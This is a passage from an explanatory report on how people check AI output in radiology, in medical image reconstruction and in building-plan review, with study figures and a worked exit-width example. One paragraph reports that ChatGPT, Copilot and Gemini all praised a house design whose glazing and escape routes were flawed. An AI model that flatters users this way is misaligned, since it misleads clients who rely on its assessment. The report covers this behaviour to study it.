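| Chest X-ray templates, agreement with experts | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
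| Screening mammograms, accuracy | 84.5% | 74.0% | 80.8% |

In both studies, the accuracy of people working with the AI fell between that of the AI alone and that of people alone. The trainees who corrected the AI's chest X-ray templates made them less accurate. The radiologists who read mammograms after the AI were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than the average radiologist who read first without it. When a radiologist read first instead of the AI, the final accuracy was 85.0%.

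Neither result is a general rule. The chest X-ray model came from the same hospital as the expert panel, which may have helped it, and the people correcting it were still in training. The researchers had also told them the model was a work in progress that could make mistakes. Six of the eight said they had little trust in it, and Khoobi and colleagues suggest that this distrust led them to reject correct suggestions.

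To do better than either the AI or the reviewer alone, a reviewer has to recognise which cases the AI got wrong. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI. Its researchers were concerned that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it flagged a healthy woman and too seldom when it flagged a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* In the London study of AI as a second reader, arbitrators also overruled some of the AI's correct recommendations.

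### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

The usual advice is to read the scan before looking at the AI's answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. Conti and colleagues note that radiologists in the MASAI trial read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. MASAI had good results, but it didn't compare this order with any other.

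Pesapane's study compared showing radiologists the AI's category before and after they gave their own answer, and found little difference. When the AI's category came first, radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong ones. When it came second, they changed a correct first answer to match the wrong category in 33.9% of cases. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a radiologist in the first group might have reached the wrong answer without the AI. That makes the small difference more disappointing, because the radiologist had already been right in all of the 33.9%.

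Reading the images before seeing the AI's output still preserves much of the AI's benefit. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then saw the AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their answers, and their sensitivity for findings that experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Reading first also leaves a record of the initial answer, so a department can see how often the AI changes readers' minds and whether those changes were correct.

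In Khoobi's study, the more experienced readers took 24 seconds per X-ray with a blank template and 19 with one the AI had filled in, while beginners took 51 and 31. If a department made readers complete their own template before seeing the AI's, it would lose those savings of 5 or 20 seconds per X-ray, and readers would need extra time to compare the two versions.

### Showing where the finding is

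An AI answer is easier to reject when it includes a location. In the London study, the software sometimes marked the wrong place, and a recommendation to recall the woman would not have revealed that error on its own.

In Pesapane's study, heatmaps reduced the share of the AI's wrong categories that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's result before reading the mammogram themselves, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it afterward. Heatmaps had a larger effect than reading order. However, the study had only six participants, and the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

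The software's marks take time to check. Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes on chest X-rays helped radiologists find the abnormality sooner but made the whole reading longer. The software can't mark an abnormality it has missed, so displaying marks helps least with misses, which were the errors that misled Taib's readers most.

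### Requiring a reason and slowing down

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that people who feel accountable for their decisions would be less prone to automation bias. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the AI. These notes would help a department learn where its software fails, but they would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking for a reason for agreement as well would remove that incentive to agree. For a flagged nodule, the radiologist could cite its edge or its growth since the last scan, and for a normal result, they could list the areas they searched.

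There is only weak evidence that asking reviewers to type a reason for each output helps, and they can learn to type the same reason every time. Online workers who labelled community conversations had to answer an extra question about each excerpt, and they still adopted many of GPT-4's suggestions. At 10 seconds each, typing reasons for 10,000 outputs would take about 28 hours. A department could reduce that time by asking for reasons only where a mistake would be serious.

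The main evidence for limiting reading speed is Rosbach's finding that people under time pressure rely more on the AI and are less accurate. In the German PRAIM study, the median reading time was 14 seconds shorter for mammograms the AI tagged as normal than for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Spending 14 more seconds on each of 10,000 tagged mammograms would take one radiologist about 39 hours. But a minimum reading time can't make anyone search the image, and a department would need to plant test errors to find out whether readers caught more of them with the extra time.

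## Checking scans that AI has reconstructed or synthesised

A radiologist who doubts an AI reading or a draft report can check it against the scan. This helps much less when AI has also produced the scan, because the image may show a lesion the patient doesn't have or omit one the patient does have. A radiologist who reads such an image correctly can still give the wrong diagnosis.

### How incomplete measurements become an image

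An MRI scanner collects radio signals from the body, and each measurement mixes signals from every point in the slice. Some measurements carry information about broad shapes, and others about edges and fine detail. A standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform turns the full set of measurements into an image. In CT, each measurement shows how much of an X-ray beam the body absorbed along one line, and a computer combines many of these measurements into an image of a slice.

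A full set of MRI measurements takes minutes to collect. A faster scan skips some of them or repeats them fewer times, so the standard calculation produces a noisy or distorted image. To train a model that repairs such images, developers take complete scans, remove some of the measurements and adjust the model until its output closely matches the complete images. When a scanner skips measurements on a new patient, the model estimates the missing information from patterns it learned from earlier patients' scans.

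The problem can be written as

*y* = *Ax* + noise,

where *x* is the true image as a list of pixel values, *A* is the scanner's measuring process and *y* is the list of measurements. Reconstruction means working back from *y* to *x*. When the scanner has skipped measurements, many different images can fit the same *y*.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or they could be 2 and 8, where the 8 is a small bright lesion. A model trained on scans in which neighbouring pixels nearly always match will output 5 and 5, which erases the lesion. A model trained mostly on scans with lesions might output 2 and 8 for a healthy patient. In both cases, the training data determines how the model splits the measured sum between the pixels. A lesion that changes the measurements by less than the noise is also hard to recover.

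Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that some errors in reconstructed images are unavoidable. If a model's images are realistic and fit the measurements, false details can only be so large. But a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will get some small details wrong, however well it is designed.

They also tested this on brain scans with only an eighth of the usual measurements. They pasted a cyst from one patient's scan into another's and adjusted it so that the measurements barely changed. The cyst did not appear in the model's reconstruction, so a patient who had it would have received a normal-looking image. A larger mass clearly changed the measurements, so a model couldn't invent that mass without contradicting them. The test simulated a scanner with one receiver coil, whereas hospital scanners have several and collect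 more information.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2020, when some entries in fastMRI, a competition to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data, added false brain structures. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Its four authors work at the FDA, but the views in the paper are their own.

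### Faster MRI and lower-dose CT

*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that reconstruction becomes more likely both to invent features and to erase real ones as scanners collect less data. An erased lesion is usually more dangerous than an invented one because it prompts no further test.

AI errors can look like normal anatomy, unlike many older kinds of image error that radiologists can recognise, such as the streaks around a metal implant. In an example from Kc and colleagues, a low-resolution CT image sharpened by a model showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The error became clear only in comparison with the original image.

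AI can also hide a sign that an MRI scan has too few measurements. When this happens in a conventional scan, parts of the image become visibly noisy. Siemens Healthineers, which makes the Deep Resolve reconstruction tools, says in its guidance that these noisy regions "are not obvious" after AI processing, although they may have lost detail through blurring.

A study of liver CT shows that a clean image can be misleading. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 cancer patients three times in one examination, once at the standard X-ray dose and twice at lower doses. Two radiologists looked for lesions without knowing the dose or the reconstruction method.

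| Scan | Noise in the liver image | Lesions of 10 mm or less detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, conventional reconstruction | 11.2 | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| 54% of the dose, AI reconstruction | 8.1 | 128 of 233 (54.9%) |
| 36% of the dose, AI reconstruction | 8.8 | 105 of 233 (45.1%) |

The AI images at the lowest dose were less noisy than the conventional ones at the standard dose, yet the radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions in them. The lower dose, not the AI, probably removed the information, because conventional reconstruction at the same low doses did no better. But the AI made the loss harder to see. The comparison somewhat favours the standard dose, since a third radiologist used the standard-dose scans to decide which lesions were real. For lesions larger than 10 mm, the drop in detection was small and not statistically significant.

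AI reconstruction may still help when the dose stays the same. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more lesions with AI reconstruction than with a conventional method applied to the same scans.

Most studies of AI-accelerated MRI have measured how good the images look. For *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) asked manufacturers for published studies of their products, which typically make scans two to four times faster. Of the 82 studies on scanner makers' own products, 94% rated image quality, but only 22% clearly tested whether radiologists could still find small lesions. Haller and colleagues think that invented and erased lesions are probably rare at the speeds recommended for clinical use, but they concede that few studies have looked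 for them. In one that did, 5 of 94 brain metastases were missed on the accelerated images, although that study used an unusual scanning method.

Other evidence suggests that less serious errors are common. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study by Hakim and colleagues of Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost, in which 84.8% of the accelerated brain sequences contained new artefacts (features that don't correspond to anatomy). An artefact needn't resemble disease, so this figure isn't a rate of invented lesions. But in two patients, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and only the other images from the same examinations showed that there was no lesion.

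AI reconstruction can invent a finding even without extreme acceleration. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI* describes a patient in Bern whose hip scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes 3 seconds. The AI-reconstructed image showed damaged and partly detached cartilage, while the conventional image showed an intact joint, though one case can't show how often this happens.

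Good image quality is weak evidence that a faster scan is safe. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced radiologists looked for prostate cancer in 120 patients' scans. The researchers removed measurements from one type of image to simulate faster scanning. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

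| Speed | Image quality (out of 4) | Accuracy from these images alone | Accuracy with the patient's other MRI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Three times faster | 2.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Six times faster | 2.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Quality ratings rose slightly while accuracy fell. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but only 25 of the patients had clinically significant cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. Accuracy fell less when radiologists could also use the patient's other, unaccelerated images. A hospital that speeds up the whole examination would lose some of that protection.

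Accelerating a scan seems to affect the detection of larger or clearer abnormalities less. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, four radiologists read scans from 88 patients. Their sensitivity for rotator cuff tears was 98% to 100% at twice the normal scanning speed and 95% to 98% at four times.

### Synthetic images that replace a scan

In radiotherapy, doctors need to know how strongly each tissue absorbs radiation. A CT scan measures this, but a model can compute a CT-like image from an MRI scan and save the patient a second examination. MRI receives little signal from solid bone or air, so the model has to infer much of their position and density from the surrounding tissue. The most serious error is a wrong density, which could lead to a wrong radiation dose. A radiologist might notice a missing bone but wouldn't see that a bone's density was 10% too low. A physicist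 can find such errors by recalculating the treatment plan on a real CT scan of the same patient.

AI can also replace an injection given before some MRI scans. The injection contains a contrast agent that makes many tumours appear bright, and a model can predict the bright areas from images taken without it. But if a small tumour has left no trace in those images, the model has no data from the patient to predict it from. There is therefore a serious risk that the synthetic image will omit the tumour, and a radiologist couldn't detect the omission from that image. An invented bright area is easier to check, since the patient can still have the injection.

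Radiologists can't judge these images by how real they look, because a convincing image can still misrepresent the patient. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* used standard MRI scans of pituitary tumours to synthesise diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue. Two experienced neuroradiologists then tried to tell the synthetic images from real ones. They recognised only 17% and 20% of the synthetic images, and their overall accuracy was 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

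### X-rays of patients who don't exist

General-purpose image generators can now produce an X-ray from a written description. Teachers can use such images to illustrate rare diseases, and developers use them to train other software. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Adding synthetic images to real training images raised the accuracy of classification software by a median of 4.3%, but training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. Only 50 of the studies included any assessment by human readers.

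The danger is that someone mistakes a generated image for a patient's scan. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them fake. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated when they didn't know the study's purpose. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average. Years of experience made no difference. The fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

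JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists interpreted real and fake images equally well, with a diagnostic accuracy of about 92% for both. They could correctly identify a fracture shown in a fake image, even though no patient had it.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists recognised 45.0% of the fake chest X-rays and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones fake. They caught only 30.2% of the hardest fakes, which were real, normal X-rays that the OpenAI model had edited to show a disease. Wang and colleagues point out that a healthy person could alter their own X-ray in this way to support an insurance claim.

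Radiologists were better at spotting fakes when they could compare images. Shown each edited fake they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease, they correctly picked the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's images and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% for guessing. Hospitals rarely have such a pair to compare.

Fakes made up 80% of the images in the first part of that study. They would be much rarer in ordinary practice, so a much larger share of the images radiologists called fake would be real. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 X-rays were fake. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, radiologists would catch 45 of the fakes but would also call about 7,600 real X-rays fake. Only about one in 170 of the X-rays they called fake would be fake.

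### Five checks on the image

No single check covers all these errors, and several of the checks require a medical physicist, a specialist who tests scanners and plans radiation doses.

| Check | What it can miss | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the raw measurements | Errors that leave no trace in the measurements | Physicist to set it up, then software |
| Repeat reconstruction | Errors that appear in every repeat | Physicist to test the method, radiologist to use the result |
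| Test object with known contents | Errors that occur only in real anatomy | Physicist |
| Comparison with a conventional image | Lesions that neither image shows | Radiologist |
| Provenance record | Errors made by a genuine scanner's own software | Neither |

To check consistency, software applies *A* to the finished image and compares the result with *y*. In the two-pixel example, an output of 5 and 8 fails because the sum is 13 instead of 10. Outputs of 5 and 5 or 2 and 8 would both pass, so passing doesn't show whether the patient has the lesion. Some models, including the one in the prostate study, apply this constraint while they build the image. Hospitals may find it hard to run the check themselves, because scanner makers often store the raw measurements in proprietary formats.

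Repeat reconstruction is a way to find the parts of an image that the measurements leave uncertain. A model that includes some randomness can produce many images from the same measurements, and software maps where they differ. If the two-pixel model returned 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 2 and 8, the radiologist would know not to rely on the difference between the pixels. But if the training scans contained no such lesions, every repeat might return 5 and 5, and the map would show high confidence in a wrong answer. Iagaru and colleagues also describe this risk. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, propose another way to estimate which parts of an image are likely to be false, but they illustrate it with astronomical images.

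A physicist can also test whether a model is stable by making tiny changes to the measurements. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, found that changes resembling random noise could easily make models add false features to images. Standard measures of image quality didn't reliably detect those features. Buğday and colleagues designed the changes to cause errors, so the results don't show how often ordinary noise would cause such errors.

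A phantom is a test object whose exact contents are known, so a physicist can compare them with a scan of it. Ordinary phantoms contain simple shapes such as discs and bars, and Kc and colleagues argue that these reveal little about how a learned model will handle a patient's anatomy. More realistic phantoms help. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* used phantoms that imitate a human neck and found that AI reconstruction made 1 cm lesions easier to detect than conventional methods did. It did not establish whether the same was true of smaller lesions.

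The most direct check is to compare the AI image with a conventional one. Kc and colleagues automate part of this by dividing both images into small patches and comparing their detail. Software flags the patches that differ most, and an expert decides whether the AI has added or removed something. The method needs a complete conventional scan, so it suits testing before a hospital adopts a product. In the Bern case, scanning every hip both ways would have taken longer than the conventional method alone. Haller and colleagues note that, in everyday work, some tools let radiologists view the unprocessed image beside the AI version. A radiologist can also look for a suspicious spot in the patient's other images, or ask for a conventional scan.

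Requesting a second scan only when something looks suspicious will catch invented lesions but not erased ones. To find erased lesions, a hospital has to scan a large group of patients with both the standard and the faster method before relying on the faster one. If AI erased 2% of small lesions, a test with 50 such lesions would have a 36% chance of finding none erased (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). The test would need about 150 lesions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one erased.

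A provenance record shows where an image came from and what has happened to it since. The scanner can attach a digital signature when it captures the image, and hospital software can later confirm that nobody has altered or replaced the file. This is a much better defence against generated X-rays than asking radiologists to spot them, and it takes none of their time. A signature can't show that a reconstruction is accurate, because the scanner would sign an image even if its own software had added a false lesion. The record should also state whether AI reconstructed the image and how many measurements the scanner skipped. Haller and colleagues warn that when an AI tool is built into the scanner, it may not be clear whether AI has enhanced the image. A radiologist who doesn't know AI was used has no reason to ask for a conventional scan.

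## Checking AI-generated drawings against the brief and the building code

Unlike a medical scan, a design for a new building shows something that does not exist yet, so checking it means comparing each drawing with the client's requirements, the site, the other drawings and the building code. Someone also has to judge whether a builder can construct the building and its owner can maintain it.

Suppose a charity wants a community hall on a plot between two houses. An AI tool produces a floor plan with a main room of 60 by 40 feet, a kitchen, toilets and a wide glazed double door facing the street.

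### Pictures and building models

An image generator produces only pixels. Its picture may look like a floor plan, but it has no scale, so nobody can tell how wide the door is. Jaafar, Sikora and colleagues (2026) note in *A Review on the Role of AI in BIM* that such floor plans often look convincing but miss the intended spatial logic.

Urbanist Architecture's *ChatGPT liked this house design so why would it fail planning permission* (2026) describes an experiment with a house image generated by Google's Nano Banana Pro. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the design positive reviews. But the image couldn't show whether anyone could escape through the bedroom windows or whether the large areas of glass would overheat the rooms. The upstairs glazing would also overlook the neighbours. The claim that the design would be refused planning permission is a prediction by Urbanist Architecture,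 which sells design services, rather than a council's decision.

Other systems produce scale drawings or a building information model (BIM), in which every wall, door and room is an object with dimensions. Software can measure either directly. The startup Blueprints AI says its software turns a sketch into permit-ready drawings and checks them against local code whenever the design changes (Under30CEO, *AI Blueprint Generator Startup Targets Permit-Ready Plans*, 2026). The company trained it on eight years of drawings approved by building departments, which may still contain faults that the departments overlooked.

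### The site and the brief

Suppose the plot is 80 feet wide and the zoning rules require 10 feet of open space on each side. That leaves 60 feet for the building. The hall is 60 feet wide on the inside, and its two 8-inch walls bring the building to 61 feet 4 inches, which is too wide. Turning the hall so that its shorter side faces the street fixes this if the plot is deep enough. Software can check this once it has the plot boundary and the wall thickness.

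The brief is the client's list of requirements, such as a kitchen that opens onto the hall. Researchers judge floor plan generators mainly by whether the requested rooms are next to each other. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026), who works at the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, tested whether plans that meet such requests also have rooms of ordinary proportions. Shao set a limit for each type of room so that 5% of real, built flats would fail. Of the plans from House-GAN++, a generator published in 2021, 33.7% failed the same test. How well a plan matched the requested layout barely predicted whether it would pass.

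Most plans from two newer generators, HouseDiffusion and GSDiff, never got a final verdict. The software rejected most of HouseDiffusion's plans before the first check because the rooms didn't fit together within the outline. Most of GSDiff's plans went no further than the proportion check because the next check requires walls that meet at right angles. Both problems may partly reflect how those generators store a plan.

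An odd proportion isn't always a mistake. The check also rejected a real kitchen measuring 1.30 by 4.57 metres, and Shao didn't test whether the rejected rooms could be furnished. US model codes don't settle which proportions are acceptable, since their only limit on room shape is the residential code's 7-foot minimum dimension. The charity might accept a long, narrow kitchen, but someone has to notice it and ask the charity.

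### Whether the drawings agree

The many sheets in the hall's permit application may contradict each other. For example, the floor plan may show a door 36 inches wide while the door schedule, a table of every door to order, lists it as 30 inches. Each sheet looks reasonable on its own, so the builder may not discover the conflict until the wrong door arrives.

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 196 tasks of this kind in March 2026. The test used real documents from public projects, and experts planted errors in many of them. The table shows the best score on five of the nine task types, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

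| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the index of sheets with the sheets themselves | 97.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| Find references to details that don't exist | 84.3 | GPT-5.4 |
| Find conflicts between drawings and written specifications | 71.8 | GPT-5.4 with added tools |
| Check notes against the parts they point to | 42.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Check contractors' proposed products against the design | 23.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with added tools |

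The models did well when they could find the error by comparing text. But to check a note, they often had to follow a line from the words to a part of the drawing. They scored 100% when the text alone revealed a wrong note and 5% when they had to look at the drawing. In the task with contractors' products, they also raised many false alarms, which a reviewer would have to dismiss.

Each model attempted each task only once, and some task types had as few as 12 examples. Mankodiya works for Nomic, which makes the added tools. All the labs involved have since released newer models, so the scores are probably out of date, but they still show which kind of consistency check was hardest.

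### From floor area to exits

The International Building Code (IBC), a model code that most US states adopt with amendments, determines how many exits the hall needs. The calculation starts with the occupant load, the number of people the exits must be designed for. A reviewer finds it by dividing the floor area by an allowance per person that depends on how people use the room. The allowance is 15 square feet for a room with tables and chairs and 7 for one with rows of loose chairs.

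The hall is 60 feet by 40 feet, or 2,400 square feet. The code requires 0.2 inches of exit width per person on a level route if there is no special fire protection.

| | Tables and chairs | Rows of chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant load | 2,400 / 15 = 160 | 2,400 / 7 = 343 |
| Total exit width required | 160 × 0.2 = 32 inches | 343 × 0.2 = 68.6 inches |
| Exits required | 2 | 2 |
| Width that must remain if one exit is blocked | 16 inches | 34.3 inches |

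The AI's plan has a double door with 68 inches of clear width, more than twice what the tables layout requires. The plan still fails because the room would hold 160 people, and the code allows a single exit from such a room only for up to 49. A double door counts as one exit, so a fire that blocked it would leave them no other way out.

The designer then adds a single door with 33 inches of clear width. The two doors must be at least half the room's diagonal apart, about 36 feet here, so the new door can't go beside the old one. With the new door at the far end of the hall, the plan passes for tables and chairs.

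The plan fails again if the charity holds a concert. The two doors together give 101 inches of exit width, well over the 68.6 required. But the code also requires at least half of that 68.6 inches to remain if any one exit is lost. With the double door blocked, the other door's 33 inches is 1.3 inches short. Only the furniture in the drawing has changed, and an image of the hall would look the same to most people.

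A reviewer who has only the floor plan can't give a final answer, because other documents can reverse the result. In a building with both sprinklers throughout and an emergency voice alarm, the required width falls to 0.15 inches per person. The concert layout then needs 51.5 inches in total and 25.7 with one exit blocked, so the 33-inch door is wide enough. A building official may also accept a lower occupant load than the formula gives.

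### Turning a rule into a program

Automated plan review uses software to check drawings against the building code. The hard part is translating a written rule into steps that a program can carry out. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) use AI to write such programs at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One example is a rule requiring every parking bay to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long.

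Experts first write the rule on minimum parking bay size as a flow chart. For each object in the building model, the program checks whether it is a parking bay and whether the rule applies on that floor. If either side measures 10 metres or more, the program refers the bay to a person, because a bay that large is probably a modelling mistake. Otherwise, it compares the length and width with the minimum and returns a pass or a fail.

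The flow chart doesn't specify how to measure the bay. Designers may draw it as a solid shape or as painted lines, and a width typed into the model may be out of date. Anand and colleagues compared four ways of measuring, and all four failed when a column stood partly inside the bay, a problem a driver would notice at once.

The experts also label the bays in an example model with the correct answers. AI agents then write a program, run it on the example and revise it until its output matches the experts' labels. The finished program is ordinary code, so it gives the same answer every time and an engineer can inspect it.

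The researchers tested the programs for ten rules on new building models containing 270 labelled objects. Programs written by GPT-5.5 matched the experts on 97.6% of objects, at an average cost of $4.59 per rule. Those written by a smaller AI model running on a local machine matched on only 55.6%. These scores are probably a little high, because they come from the best version of each program. The cost excludes the time the experts spent writing flow charts and labelling examples. Each program also checks only one rule and doesn't account for interactions between rules.

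A program that checks exit widths would also rely on the designer's label for the hall. If the designer has labelled it as a room with tables, the program will calculate an occupancy of 160 and pass the 33-inch door. A better program would refer any large room with movable furniture to a person, who could ask the charity whether it plans to hold concerts there.

### Reading a PDF

Many applicants submit PDF drawings, in which a door may be only an arc and a gap in a line. *Towards an automated AI-based framework* lists the steps software must take before it can apply a rule.

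This 2026 framework finds the drawing's scale, detects objects such as doors and marks out the building elements. An error at any step affects the result. If a scale error made measurements 5% too large, the software would measure the hall's 33-inch door as 34.65 inches and wrongly pass it for concerts.

In January 2026, *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models read drawings. The best models correctly answered up to 95% of questions about text in the drawings, but they did much worse at counting doors and windows on 120 floor plans.

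| Model | Exact number of doors | Exact number of windows | Exact number of bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% |

Bedrooms usually have a written label, which probably explains the difference between the bedroom and door counts. Requiring an exact count is strict, and Gemini's door counts were off by 15% on average, but whether the hall passed depended on one door. Kondratenko and colleagues advise against using these AI models as the only check on fire escape routes or travel distances. Newer ones may count better, but a digital building model already lists the doors, so they don't have to be counted from a drawing.

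### Singapore, Los Angeles and Denver

Singapore has gone furthest in asking for building models. Its CORENET X platform lets seven agencies review the same model at once. Since October 1, 2026, the government has required new projects of 5,000 square metres or more to use the platform, according to The Straits Times' *Designing buildings with maintenance features can help cut upkeep, manpower costs*. CNA's *Inside the digital regulatory ecosystem powering Singapore’s new builds*, a sponsored feature, reports that the whole approval process is expected to take up to 20% less time. Most of that saving would come from joint review rather than automated checking.

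CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes a first version of the platform's automated checker, which looks for corrupted files, missing information and breaches of selected rules, such as low headroom or undersized bicycle bays. Designers are meant to use it before they submit, and the agencies still review the model. The description gives no release date or error rates.

Los Angeles adopted AI checking to speed up rebuilding after the fires of January 2025. The software, eCheck from the Australian company Archistar, reads PDF drawings. LA County first used it to check zoning rules for single-family houses in two burned areas (LA County, 2025). By March 2026, it could also check some building rules, including room sizes, stairs, windows and smoke alarms, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). It did not check structural plans and calculations, energy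 documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans.

County staff still review the plans after receiving the software's report. Archistar's staff in Los Angeles also review every plan, according to Gordon (2025) on the company's website, so some of the accuracy of an applicant's report may come from human review. The county's presentation raises the question of how to check the software's accuracy but gives no figures. According to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), the city verifies the tool together with Archistar, so the vendor helps judge its own product.

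Denver uses AI mainly to catch incomplete applications. In March 2026, the city approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million for CivCheck, which flags missing documents and errors before an application reaches a reviewer. Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that only about 37% of applications are accepted the first time, and that the city wants to raise this to 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, said local architects doubted that AI could handle complex zoning codes and site-specific conditions.

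PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* (2026) reports that human reviewers in Denver still evaluate the final plans, although their department cut 59 budgeted posts for 2026. A rise in first-time acceptance could mean that applicants were correcting their mistakes earlier, or that busy reviewers trusted the software and looked less carefully. To tell the difference, Denver would need reviewers to check a sample of plans without seeing the software's results.

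Honolulu has required applicants for residential permits to use CivCheck since September 2026. Hawaii Public Radio's *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* (2026) reports supporters' claim that the software cuts review times by 70%, but that figure doesn't show how many violations it finds.

Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that an AI permit tool was 87% accurate at finding missing items and 92% accurate at judging whether a design complies. But a tool that never flagged anything would also score 92% on compliance if only 8% of the items were violations. A city that wants to reduce human review needs to know what share of violations the software catches and what share of its warnings are wrong.

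### Building and maintaining the hall

A plan can pass every code check and still be hard to build or maintain. Suppose the hall has a flat roof that meets the taller wall of the entrance. The waterproof layer has to turn up the wall and tuck behind the wall's outer surface, or rain will run in behind the layer. The builder must also be able to reach the joint and install the layers in the right order. An architect who has seen such joints leak will look for this detail, even if the drawing shows only two lines meeting.

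In *What AI means for creative authorship in architecture*, Bates argues that common AI models can't weigh cost against durability or understand how materials weather and let in water. He works for Chaos, which sells visualisation software to architects, and he offers no test results. His argument is strongest for image generators, since their pictures contain no information about the layers inside a wall. A system that outputs detailed building models could copy a joint that has worked before, though someone would have to judge whether it suits the new building.

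Design decisions also affect maintenance. If the hall's heating unit is on the roof and there is no safe way up, every repair will need scaffolding. The Straits Times reports that the designers of Shaw Tower in Singapore included a fixed ladder to the cooling tower. Singapore's building authority estimates that the ladder will save more than S$750,000 over the equipment's life and pay for itself in three years. Across three commercial buildings, similar features added 0.6% to 1.5% to construction costs and could save S$310,000 to S$950,000 a year. The authority promotes such designs, and the savings are estimates, but the example shows how much an owner can lose on a building that complies with the code.

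### Which plan checks need an architect

Many plan checks don't need an architect. Once someone has decided how the hall will be used, calculating the exit width takes only multiplication and division. A trained technician or a program can do it, and a program won't make mistakes from fatigue. Cyrus Symoom, whose company Clariti owns CivCheck, told Hawaii Public Radio that thousands of rules are hard for a person to go through but "very straightforward for an AI". He has a product to sell. The results from Singapore support his claim for simple rules applied to well-made building models, but they don't justify the same confidence about PDFs.

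Software can detect some of the faults that fall outside the written rules, which are often said to be the most expensive. Mankodiya and colleagues say that poor coordination between architects, engineers and builders is often the main cause of delays and overspending, though they don't give figures. CORENET X's checker looks for models from different disciplines that don't line up. Software can also find a duct that passes through a beam if both are in the same building model, while an engineer checks separately that the beam is strong enough.

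Building codes require walls and roofs to keep out rain. Whether a drawing meets this requirement depends on how several materials overlap and whether a builder can assemble them correctly, so a reviewer can't confirm it by measuring one dimension.

Software could check for some unusual uses of a building, but others would need a human reviewer. A permit form could include a question about whether the charity will ever put out rows of chairs, and software could do the rest. But somebody had to know that community halls hold concerts before the form could include that question. A standard form will work for uses that its writers already know about. If the hall also serves as a night shelter, with people asleep on the floor, the charity would need a reviewer who can recognise that the form contains the wrong questions.

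## Checking the structure with an independent calculation

A community hall can have enough exits and still have a roof beam that is too weak. Long before generative AI, structural engineers relied on analysis programs whose output they couldn't follow line by line, because such a program may solve thousands of equations at once. To check the program, an engineer calculates a few of the most important forces with a simpler method and compares them with its results.

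### A hand check of one beam

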